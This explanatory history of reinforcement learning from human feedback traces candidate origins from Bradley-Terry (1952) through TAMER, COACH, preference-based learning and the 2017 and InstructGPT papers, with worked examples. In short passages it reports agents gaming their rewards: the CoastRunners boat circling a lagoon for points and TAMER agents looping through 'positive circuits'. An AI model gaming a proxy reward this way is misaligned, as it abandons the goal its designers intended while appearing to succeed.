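# Who gets credit for reinforcement learning from human feedback

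## The method and the kinds of credit at issue

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In its most familiar form, a person compares two of the system's answers and picks the better one, and after many thousands of these choices the system's answers shift towards what people prefer. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way and named the method when it announced the chatbot in 2022, which is how most people outside the field came to hear of it. The ideas are much older, and histories of the method start in different places and name different people as its originators.

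### Agent, policy, reward and return

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives some information about its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, which today is usually a neural network. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the example of a thermostat learning to keep a room at 70°F. It can turn the heater on or off, and it earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. Over many runs, the choices that led to more reward become more likely, and the policy settles into something like "on below 70, off otherwise".

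The agent learns to maximize the return, which is the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Suppose the room starts at 60°F and warms by three degrees a step while the heater is on. The thermostat earns nothing at 60, 63 and 66, then its first point at 69. If γ is 0.9, that point is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the start. Leaving the heater off earns nothing, but an agent that looked only one step ahead would expect the same reward from either choice.

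For many tasks, unlike running a thermostat, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper that some accounts treat as the origin of RLHF, gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which function would measure whether an egg is properly scrambled. Engineers can write a simpler reward that roughly tracks the goal, but the agent may then score very well on that reward without achieving the goal.

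Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a case of this in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players understand the goal as finishing the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI had assumed that the points would be a good enough guide. The agent ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The learning had worked, because the points for targets had made going in circles the optimal policy, as DeepMind (2020) later explained. Clark and Amodei listed human feedback among the possible remedies, and Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper.

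Another of their remedies was demonstration, in which a person does the task and the system copies them or infers a reward from what they did. This only helps when someone can do the task. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike ours, which people find hard to control by hand. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that a system trained on demonstrations struggles to do better than its demonstrator. Judging a result is easier, because people can often recognise a good one that they could not have produced.

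### The procedure in three steps

The most direct way to use a person's judgement would be to have the person reward the agent as it runs. But an agent in a video game may need thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues call human reward at that volume "prohibitively expensive". The modern procedure instead trains a model to give the reward in the person's place.

First, people compare outputs and say which they prefer. They watch two short clips of play if the system plays a game, or read two or more answers to the same prompt if it is a language model. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and that they were equally useful for learning what people want.

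Second, engineers fit a reward model to those comparisons. This is a function, again usually a neural network, that scores a piece of behaviour. Training adjusts it until the outputs people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score behaviour that no person has judged, which reduces the amount of human judging needed.

Third, engineers train the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reward model's score in place of the environment's reward. Because the score is a proxy, optimising it too hard can produce outputs that score well but that people dislike, as with the boat in the lagoon. With language models, engineers usually subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs move further from those of the model it started as. Training then maximises the expected score minus β times that distance. A larger β keeps the model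 closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase the score.

The three steps can overlap and repeat. Christiano and colleagues ran them at the same time, sending out new clips for comparison while the policy was still learning. The method can also be divided into three steps differently. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, first trains the model on answers written by people. It then treats the comparisons and the reward model as a single step, followed by reinforcement learning. Lambert also counts training on written answers as part of the standard recipe, though the 2017 method for games and simulated robots did not include it.

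Games also differ from language models in that each action changes what the agent faces next. In the standard language-model setup, as Lambert describes it, the prompt comes from a fixed dataset, the whole answer counts as one action, and the reward model gives one score for all of it, usually with no discounting. The problem in the thermostat example, accepting no reward now to get one later, mostly disappears. People who think of RLHF as a way to teach agents to act over time will therefore probably look for its origins in a different literature from people who think of it as a way to get better answers from a chatbot.

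### From comparisons to scores

People's choices contain no numbers, and reinforcement learning runs on numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics much older than the rest of the method. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Bradley Terry model*, gives its source as a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry in the journal *Biometrika*. The model supposes that each item has a hidden score and that people's choices reflect the scores imperfectly. If clip A has a total score of a, and clip B a total score of b, then

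P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a.

Suppose the reward model scores the three steps of clip A at 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which sum to 2, and its scores for the steps of clip B sum to 1. The model then predicts a 73 percent chance that a person will prefer A, because exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) is 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73.

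Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(a) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))), so only the difference between the scores matters. Totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent. Equal totals give 50 percent, and a gap of three gives about 95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The usual reward model for language uses the same formula, but it gives a single score to a whole answer, while Christiano and colleagues add up scores over the steps of a clip.

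To fit a reward model, engineers use the formula to infer scores from the choices people made. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty over all the comparisons. People who occasionally contradict themselves do little harm, because the model already gives a 27 percent probability to the other choice in a comparison like this one.

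### Timeline, 1952 to 2022

- 1952: Bradley and Terry, "The rank analysis of incomplete block designs"
- 2001: Isbell and colleagues, human reward
- 2008: Knox and Stone, TAMER
- 2011: Akrour and colleagues, preference-based reinforcement learning
- 2011: Cheng and colleagues, preference-based reinforcement learning
- 2012: Wilson and colleagues, trajectory preference queries
- 2017: MacGlashan and colleagues, COACH
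- 2017: Christiano and colleagues, "Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences"
- 2018: Warnell and colleagues, Deep TAMER
- 2019: Ziegler and colleagues, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences"
- 2020: Stiennon and colleagues, summarisation
- 2021: Askell and colleagues, an early use of the name RLHF
- 2022: Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT
- 2022: OpenAI, ChatGPT

### What "inventing" it could mean

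The claim that a person or group invented RLHF can mean at least six things, which people often conflate.

Credit could be for having the idea, which is roughly that a person's judgement can replace a reward nobody knows how to write. This kind of credit is the hardest to assign a date. Stated loosely enough, the idea covers any machine that learns from praise or scolding, and Kaufmann and colleagues list work on learning from human rewards from as far back as 2001.

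A formal statement also needs definitions and equations exact enough for others to build on. But equations can appear long before the method that uses them. The statisticians Bradley and Terry published the formula in 1952 in work that involved no learning agent, and it would be unreasonable to credit them with RLHF for the formula alone.

Credit can also go to the first working system, rather than the first formal statement. For this method, that ought to mean a system that learned from real people. In 2012, Wilson and colleagues set out how to learn from comparisons of short clips, and Christiano and colleagues say that their own way of asking for feedback closely follows it. But the judgements in the 2012 experiments were synthetic, drawn from the researchers' own statistical model. Wilson and colleagues may therefore count as inventors under one kind of credit and as forerunners under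 another.

The 2017 paper claims credit for scale. It says that the basic approach "has been considered previously" and that its key contribution is to bring human feedback to deep reinforcement learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. Scaling up a method deserves credit, since many methods work only on toy problems. But this kind of credit is a matter of degree, because a later group can always scale the method further.

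Making the first useful product is another kind of achievement. It is weak evidence of who thought of the method, though far fewer people would be asking about that without InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

The last kind of credit is for the name. Kaufmann and colleagues trace "RLHF" to papers from 2021 and 2022 and note that the 2017 paper used the older term, preference-based reinforcement learning. That paper does contain a phrase very close to the later name, "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback", but in a sentence about other people's experiments, including TAMER and COACH.

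The term RLHF is newer than some of the work it is applied to, so who is a candidate for credit depends largely on how broadly the term is defined. Kaufmann and colleagues include any approach in which human feedback defines the agent's objective, even if the feedback is plain numerical ratings. The agents of 2008 easily meet that definition. Kaufmann and colleagues also report a narrower usage that ties RLHF to reward models and deep reinforcement learning, which would shift credit much more towards work from 2017.

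### The four claims

Four contributions have a case for credit. In 2008, TAMER, which trained agents by human reward, already had a person score an agent's behaviour and the agent learn a model of those scores to act on. In 2011, two groups working independently on preference-based reinforcement learning replaced numerical rewards with comparisons and rankings, the kind of feedback on which the modern method depends. The 2017 paper combined comparisons, a neural reward model and deep reinforcement learning in one system that worked on tasks far harder than anyone had taught by human feedback before. From 2019 onwards, researchers at OpenAI applied these ideas to language models and developed the procedure behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which is what most people now mean by RLHF.

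The dispute consists mostly of differing accounts of where RLHF began. Lambert, whose short history deliberately concentrates on the work that led to ChatGPT, describes the 2017 paper as "introducing RLHF" and TAMER as one of the first papers with a similar approach. Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF broadly but place the origin of its modern form in 2011. The researchers who would gain most from claiming credit have been fairly careful in print. In the 2017 paper, Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two earlier papers by Akrour's group. Ouyang and colleagues, who include Christiano and Leike from the 2017 paper, cite that paper when they trace RLHF to the training of simulated robots and Atari agents. They write that their own method follows the language-model work of 2019 and 2020.

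## The case for agents trained by human reward: TAMER and COACH

The earliest of the four claims comes from research in which a person watches an agent and presses a key when it does something good or bad. The central example is TAMER, from 2008. By then researchers had been letting people give agents rewards for several years. Their observations about how people give rewards matter for both TAMER and COACH, a rival method from January 2017.

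### Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen

LambdaMOO was a text-only online world where users typed speech and gestures to each other in shared rooms. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that joined LambdaMOO's Living Room as a character. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, bringing up sports or introducing two users to each other. Users could type commands to reward or punish it, and hugs and spanks counted as weaker rewards and punishments. An earlier paper, *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000), mentions that users had been doing such things to Cobot long before it could learn from them.

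Between May and October 2000, 254 users rewarded or punished Cobot 3,171 times. Most lost interest quickly, and 218 gave 20 signals or fewer. One enthusiast, "User M", gave feedback on 594 actions and clearly liked roll calls, a word game in which users chime in to agree with a statement. The policy Cobot learned for User M chose roll calls 99 percent of the time. But the average reward fell over the five months, which would normally mean the learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues attributed this partly to boredom and partly to satisfied users, who saw no need to keep rewarding behaviour they already liked.

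The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback", read literally, describes Cobot quite well, because Cobot ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with rewards from real people. The feedback went straight into the algorithm, without a separate reward model of how people gave it.

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, at MIT, were more interested in the people giving the rewards. They had people teach a simulated robot by reinforcement learning, adding the person's reward to the reward from the task. A standard algorithm treats reward as a consequence of what the agent has already done. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) found in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* that people also used it to direct the robot towards what it should do next. When they changed the robot so that people could guide it, it learned significantly better in a second study. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal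 reported in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that people also changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. Human reward evidently carries more information than automatically computed reward, and an algorithm that treats the two alike will misread some of it.

### How TAMER works

Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008), short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, set out a method for people with no technical training to teach an agent. Stone had also co-written the Cobot papers. The method removed the task's own reward and left the person's feedback as the only standard: "Behavior is correct if and only if the human trainer deems it correct."

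The person watches the agent and presses one key for good and another for bad. The agent uses each press as a training example to fit a function, Ĥ, that predicts how this person would reward an action. On its next turn, it computes Ĥ for every available action and takes the one with the highest value. If the person presses nothing, Ĥ doesn't change, because the person may have looked away or may be satisfied.

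In Tetris, an action is a placement of the falling piece. The agent describes each placement by how it would change the board, for instance the heights of the columns and the number of holes, which are empty cells with a block somewhere above them. Ĥ is a weighted sum of those changes. After each piece of feedback, the agent subtracts the reward it predicted from the reward it got, and uses this error to adjust every weight:

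new weight = old weight + α × error × change in that feature

where α is a small number that sets how far one piece of feedback can move the weights.

Suppose Ĥ used only two features, the change in the number of holes and the change in the height of the tallest column, and both weights started at 0. The agent drops a piece that leaves one hole and makes the tallest column two rows higher, and the trainer presses the negative key, worth −1. Ĥ had predicted 0, so the error is −1. If α is 0.1, the weight on holes becomes −0.1 and the weight on height becomes −0.2. For the next piece, a placement that leaves another hole and adds one row has a predicted reward of −0.3. A placement that leaves no hole and lowers the tallest column by one row has a predicted reward of 0.2, so the agent chooses it, even though the trainer has never judged such a placement.

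Tetris is slow enough for a trainer to judge each piece separately. In faster tasks, the agent has acted again before the person can react. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore divided the credit from each key press among several recent actions, according to how likely the person was to have meant each one. They tried this on Mountain Car, in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb out. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press referred to some moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. If the person presses just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25 percent, and the two before that get 37.5 percent each.

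A TAMER agent considers only the reward it expects for its next action, which means a discount factor of 0. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, defend this with an example from checkers. A person who sees that a move will lead to trouble later may punish it even if it loses no pieces. The person has already looked ahead, so the agent doesn't need to. Learning Ĥ, the agent's model of human reward, then becomes an ordinary prediction problem, and Knox and Stone wrote in 2008 that their algorithm "should not be seen as a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm" in the standard textbook sense.

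### The Tetris experiment

Nine people trained Tetris agents. Five knew artificial intelligence well and four had no background in computer science. They all practised on two runs before the one that counted. In that run, the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average in their third game. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that had learned without a person:

| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Lines cleared at peak | Games needed to reach peak |
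|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method with reinforcement learning | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER reached a decent level far sooner than any other method, but its final level was far worse than the best of the others. Most trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent would get no better. TAMER's lead in speed was a little smaller than the table suggests, because one version of the relational method cleared about 42 lines in its third game. Its developers discarded that version because it had unlearned its skill by the fifth.

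The results on Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, were less dramatic. TAMER agents did better on average than a standard reinforcement learning agent tuned to learn fast. Against one tuned for later performance, they were ahead for the first five episodes and roughly level afterwards.

People who did not know how the agent learned, including some who could not program, taught it a task through a model of their judgements. For the question of who invented RLHF, that matters more than the final scores.

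### COACH and feedback that depends on the agent

TAMER needs people to reward an action fairly consistently. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a model that could keep adjusting. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that trainers' inconsistency goes beyond this gradual drift.

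They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain tiles. After each step, the person gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels ranging from a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The dog was in fact following a script. For two rounds it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the person's group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden tiles but was longer than necessary.

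Whether people rewarded or punished the first step of that third round depended on what the dog had done before. Their feedback averaged 9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been passable all along, and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback behaves like what reinforcement learning calls an advantage. The advantage of an action is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

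where Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it just follows its policy from the start. Suppose an action leads to an expected return of 5. For an agent whose usual behaviour in that situation earns 2, the advantage is 3. Once the agent has improved and usually earns 8, the same action has an advantage of −3. When the agent always takes the action, the advantage is 0. That would explain why Cobot's satisfied users went quiet.

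The algorithm they built on this idea is COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second component that estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. If the person gives feedback f after action a, the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, change by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

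Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move θ to raise that probability. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by the probability stops common actions from dominating because the agent tries them more often. If people's feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. People don't compute advantages in their heads, but the dog experiment suggests that their feedback tends to rise and fall with the advantage.

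The researchers then taught five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to give rewards of +1, +4 or −1. Teaching and checking each behaviour took less than two minutes. They also tried TAMER, which learned the three simpler behaviours, such as following a ball, but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts.

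TAMER also tended to forget. In one test, the trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. This was less reward than Ĥ had predicted, so the prediction for staying still fell below the one for driving, and the robot drove forward. With COACH, a reward for staying always makes staying more likely. The robot tests are weak evidence that COACH is better in general, because the results were qualitative and the trainer was a co-author. The dog experiment used outside participants and supports its own conclusion much better.

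In 2015, Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar presented an unrelated method also called COACH, short for COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans. The person tells the agent to increase or decrease the size of the action it is taking (Celemin and Ruiz del Solar, 2019). This is an instruction about what to do differently, so it is further from RLHF than a judgement of how well the agent did.

### The claim to priority

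The best argument for TAMER is that in 2008, nine years before the paper by Christiano and colleagues, Knox and Stone had an agent acting on a reward model learned from real people's judgements. The earlier Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen projects used real people's rewards but did not model them. Wilson and colleagues learned from comparisons in 2012, but used synthetic judgements.

Knox and Stone in 2008 and Christiano and colleagues in 2017 gave two of the same reasons for training agents with human feedback. The first is that the reward for some tasks is hard to define. Knox and Stone's example is driving, where the agent has to stay on the road, avoid obstacles and go fast. The second is that some robots have too many moving parts for a person to control, but people can still judge how well the robot is doing. Knox and Stone also said that a good enough model of the person's reward would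 let the agent carry on after the person had left.

COACH adds little to this claim. It came out only five months before the 2017 paper, and it uses the person's feedback to change the policy directly, without a reward model. In that respect it is closer to Cobot. TAMER did have a reward model but, by its inventors' own account, no reinforcement learning.

### Future reward

That admission is probably the strongest objection to the claim, because if TAMER is not reinforcement learning, it can hardly be the origin of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The practical drawback is that the trainer has to judge the agent's behaviour move by move, because the agent never plans ahead.

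The objection is weaker for language models than for games, because a chatbot usually has no later reward to plan for. In this respect InstructGPT is more like TAMER than the game-playing agents of 2017 were. However, a Tetris agent can calculate the predicted reward for every legal placement and take the best, while a language model can't score every possible answer to a question. It needs a policy trained to produce good answers directly, which the original TAMER didn't have.

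Knox and Stone did go on to combine their reward model with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, their 2012 paper, has a title one word away from the modern name and describes why the combination was hard. People tend to give more reward than punishment, so an agent trained to maximize future reward can find a loop of moves that earns more reward than it loses, and repeat it forever. Reaching the goal would end the task and stop the reward. Knox and Stone call this problem "positive circuits". In their experiment, two-thirds of the trainers had accidentally created at least one such loop. The boat in CoastRunners went round a similar loop to collect the game's points.

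In 2013, Knox and Stone solved this in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* by changing the task so that an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start. Reaching the goal no longer cut off the reward, so the agent had no reason to avoid the goal. Their new algorithm, VI-TAMER, fits Ĥ to the person's key presses as before, but then uses Ĥ as the reward for value iteration, which repeatedly updates its estimate of the long-run reward each situation leads to. By their account, it was the first algorithm to learn successfully from human reward while giving real weight to future reward.

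They tested it on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells. They varied the discount factor γ between groups. At γ = 0.99, 19 agents learned the task well. To check whether these agents had learned where the goal was or only a route to it, the researchers started each one from ten different cells off the shortest path, and 18 of the 19 reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at 0.7 or 0. Knox and Stone saw a "tantalizing prospect" that an agent might learn a much better policy than its trainer had in mind.

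So by 2013 Knox and Stone had a reward model fitted to real people's feedback and a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximised the long-run score. This is a much stronger candidate for the origin of RLHF than the 2008 system alone. But the task had only 30 cells. VI-TAMER needed to know how every action would change the agent's position, and it updated every cell about 40 times between moves, which would be impractical in a large task. When Knox and Stone tried a version that concentrated its updates near the agent, as a large task would require, agents took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 in the original version.

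### Ratings, small tasks and Deep TAMER

TAMER learned from ratings, while the modern method usually learns from comparisons. The definition that Kaufmann and colleagues use is broad enough to include learning from ratings, but the dog experiment shows that ratings have a technical weakness. If people rate the same step above or below zero depending on what the agent did earlier, a model fitted to those ratings will mix up how good an action is with what the trainer had come to expect. When people compare two clips, they at least judge both at the same moment, and probably by much the same standard. In 2009 Knox and Stone noted that Ĥ only has to put the available actions in the same order as the trainer would, but they still asked people for numbers.

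The small tasks are harder to excuse. The Tetris agent used a weighted sum of 22 features that researchers had chosen by hand. The 2009 paper names neural networks with several layers as another suitable way to represent Ĥ, but its experiments did not use one. Warnell and colleagues, who included Stone, eventually used such a network in Deep TAMER, which learned the Atari game Bowling from a person's live feedback. They released the paper in September 2017 and published it at a conference in 2018.

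Deep TAMER appeared about three months after the 2017 paper, so it can't be credited with bringing human feedback to deep learning first. It suggests that the 2008 design could work with neural networks, and that some of its early limits came from the models Knox and Stone had used. The gap is too short to tell whether the OpenAI and DeepMind work prompted Deep TAMER or whether both groups were already working on the same idea. Success at one Atari game is also weak evidence that live ratings could have taught agents the range of games and simulated robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues reported.

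## The case for preference-based reinforcement learning

TAMER and COACH need a person to turn a judgement into a number, even if the number is only +1 or −1. In 2011, two groups at the same European machine learning conference proposed learning from comparisons instead. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag wanted an expert to say which of a robot's attempts was better. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, by Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, trained agents on comparisons between actions. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli used comparisons of short clips in 2012. People who date RLHF to 2011 or 2012 have this work in mind.

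### Why comparisons replaced numbers

Many reward functions contain numbers that are more or less made up. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, a longer version of the German group's paper, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) take an example from an earlier study that used reinforcement learning to choose chemotherapy doses. The researchers in that study set the reward for a patient's death at −60, but −600 would have been just as justified. Their full reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores, and they noted that these choices strongly influenced the results.

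It is often obvious which of two outcomes or actions is better, but not what numerical value each should have. In football, for example, a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal. Chess annotators mark moves on a scale from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, without estimating how many games each mistake would lose.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had a different problem in swarm robotics, where many small, cheap robots act together. The designer knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should do, so she can't write a reward for a single robot or show it how to behave. But she can watch two attempts and say which was better. On a poster for *Interactive Robot Education*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag call this the "least demanding alternative" to writing a reward function or giving demonstrations.

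Another common argument for comparisons is that people rank more reliably than they score. This is plausible, and the virtual dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues shows one way ratings go wrong. But the main papers of 2011 and 2012 contain no measurements to support it, because their experiments used simulated judges.

### A robot that practises against a learned score

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, describe a loop with four steps:

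1. The robot demonstrates a policy.
2. The expert ranks the demonstration against earlier ones.
3. The robot fits a function that scores behaviour, so that demonstrations the expert ranked higher get higher scores.
4. The robot uses this function to find a promising new policy, which it demonstrates next.

The policy was a small neural network with 121 weights. Scoring the weights directly worked badly, because a tiny change to one of them can send the robot left instead of right at an obstacle and alter everything it does afterwards. Akrour and colleagues therefore scored the robot's behaviour. The robot groups similar combinations of sensor and motor readings into states, such as driving straight ahead with a wall close on the left. A demonstration then becomes a list of the share of time the robot spent in each state, and its score is a weighted sum of those shares:

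score = w₁ × share₁ + w₂ × share₂ + …

For each pair of demonstrations the expert has ranked, the fitting procedure tries to put the better one at least 1 point ahead while keeping the weights small.

Suppose there are only two states, facing a wall and facing open floor. In demonstration A, the robot faces a wall 80 percent of the time and open floor 20 percent. In demonstration B, it faces a wall 30 percent of the time and open floor 70 percent, and the expert prefers B. The smallest weights that put B one point ahead are −1 for walls and +1 for open floor, which give A a score of −0.6 and B a score of 0.4. A new policy that faced open floor 90 percent of the time would score 0.8, and the robot can calculate that without the expert.

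This function serves as a reward model. Its weights act as rewards for each time step, because the weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spends in each state equals the average weight of the states it passes through. Christiano and colleagues also summed rewards over time steps, but computed them with a neural network.

In the fourth step, the robot makes seven random variations of its current best policy, tries them and keeps the best. In the maze experiment it did this ten times between demonstrations, so the expert saw one policy out of about 70. The learned score alone would not reward exploration, since states that no demonstration has visited have a weight of 0, so Akrour and colleagues added a bonus for policies that differ from the ones the expert has already seen.

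The maze was hard because the robot's infrared sensors reached only 6 cm, so all places far from a wall looked alike. On average over 41 runs, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations. Without a learned score, when the expert had to judge every candidate, it took 140 demonstrations. In a second task, in which two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, the learned score made learning about ten times faster.

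Akrour and colleagues had started from doubts about simulators, but they ran these tests in one to make them reproducible. They also simulated the expert, using a rule that preferred whichever policy came closer to the goal or reached it sooner.

### Choosing what to ask next

An expert's patience is limited, so it matters which policy the robot shows her. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced the exploration bonus with a more principled way to choose. After a few comparisons, many different sets of weights still fit the expert's answers. APRIL looks for the demonstration with the highest expected value of

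max(score of the new demonstration, score of the best so far)

averaged over all those sets of weights. The maximum is there because the expert can always keep the old favourite if she dislikes the new attempt.

Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and the best demonstration so far scores 0.5 under both. A safe candidate scores 0.6 under both, so its value is 0.6. A risky candidate scores 1 under one set of weights and 0 under the other. Its value is 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5, so the robot shows the risky one. If the expert likes it, the robot gains a lot, and if she doesn't, the robot learns which weights to discard. With many states, the exact average takes too much computation, so APRIL uses an approximation.

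Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a version of the chemotherapy problem. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. APRIL received no demonstration and was told only whether each attempt was better than the best one before it. It matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 attempts on both tasks.

The preferences again came from a rule. For chemotherapy, the rule ranked the treatment with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity after 12 months highest. Fürnkranz and colleagues objected to this kind of sum because it assumes that someone knows how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth.

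### Allowing for mistakes

Unlike such a rule, people get tired or confused, especially at the start, when every attempt looks equally hopeless, and near the end, when the attempts are all good and hard to tell apart. *Programming by Feedback* (2014), by Akrour, Schoenauer, Jean-Christophe Souplet and colleagues, presents a method designed to allow for the resulting mistakes.

They supposed that the user has a true score for each demonstration and makes mistakes only when two scores are within some margin δ of each other. If the better one leads by z, and z is smaller than δ, the user picks it with probability

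(δ + z) / 2δ

With a margin δ of 1 and a lead of 0.5, the user has a 75 percent chance of choosing correctly. Once the lead exceeds the margin, the user is always right, whereas the Bradley-Terry model allows a small chance of error however large the lead. Because δ is unknown, the computer averages over every value from 0 up to a chosen maximum. A higher maximum means that it treats the user's choices as less reliable.

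Oddly, equally competent simulated users made more mistakes in the experiments when the computer underestimated them. This happened because the computer learned more slowly and kept showing them poor attempts, which were harder to compare.

The table shows how many attempts the judge had to assess in the three papers. In 2011 the judge ranked each attempt against all earlier ones, but from 2012 the judge compared it only with the best so far.

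| Paper | Task | Attempts judged | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | Simulated robot crosses a maze | 39 | Fixed rule |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Mountain Car | 15 | Fixed rule |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Simulated chemotherapy | 15 | Fixed rule |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Moving around a grid of 25 squares | 30 | Simulated user who makes mistakes |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 | Simulated user who makes mistakes |
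| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Riding a simulated bicycle | 15 | Simulated user who makes mistakes |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Nao robot reaches a target pose, 13 states | 10 | Not stated |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Nao robot reaches a target pose, 20 states | 24 | Not stated |

Akrour and colleagues conclude that a user can teach simple behaviours to Nao, a real humanoid robot, in minutes. One of the target poses was a raised hand, and the results are averages over only five runs. The researchers don't state whether a person or a program judged the robot's attempts.

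### Ranking actions

Fürnkranz and colleagues used comparisons differently. Their agent learns which action to prefer in each situation and never learns a score for behaviour.

To compare two actions, the method runs a simulation twice from the same situation. The agent takes one action in the first run and the other in the second, then follows its current policy. The method repeats this several times and records a preference for an action if it leads to the better run significantly more often. It uses many such preferences to train a separate small model for each pair of actions. In a new situation, the agent has all the pairwise models vote and takes the action that ranks highest. The method then repeats the procedure with this improved policy.

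An older version of the method could learn from a situation only if one action was clearly better than all the others. Such situations get rarer as the number of actions grows. In a pole-balancing task with nine actions, the older version could use 27 percent of the situations it sampled. The version by Fürnkranz and colleagues could use 78 percent, because it needed only one clear preference between two actions.

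Their chemotherapy experiment trained a learner without the arbitrary numbers. They ranked a treatment the patient survived above one the patient did not. If the patient survived both, they preferred a treatment only if it was at least as good on both toxicity and tumour size. Otherwise they left the two treatments unranked. After training on 1,000 simulated patients, the learned policy had a significantly lower death rate on 200 new ones than any fixed dose or a random one.

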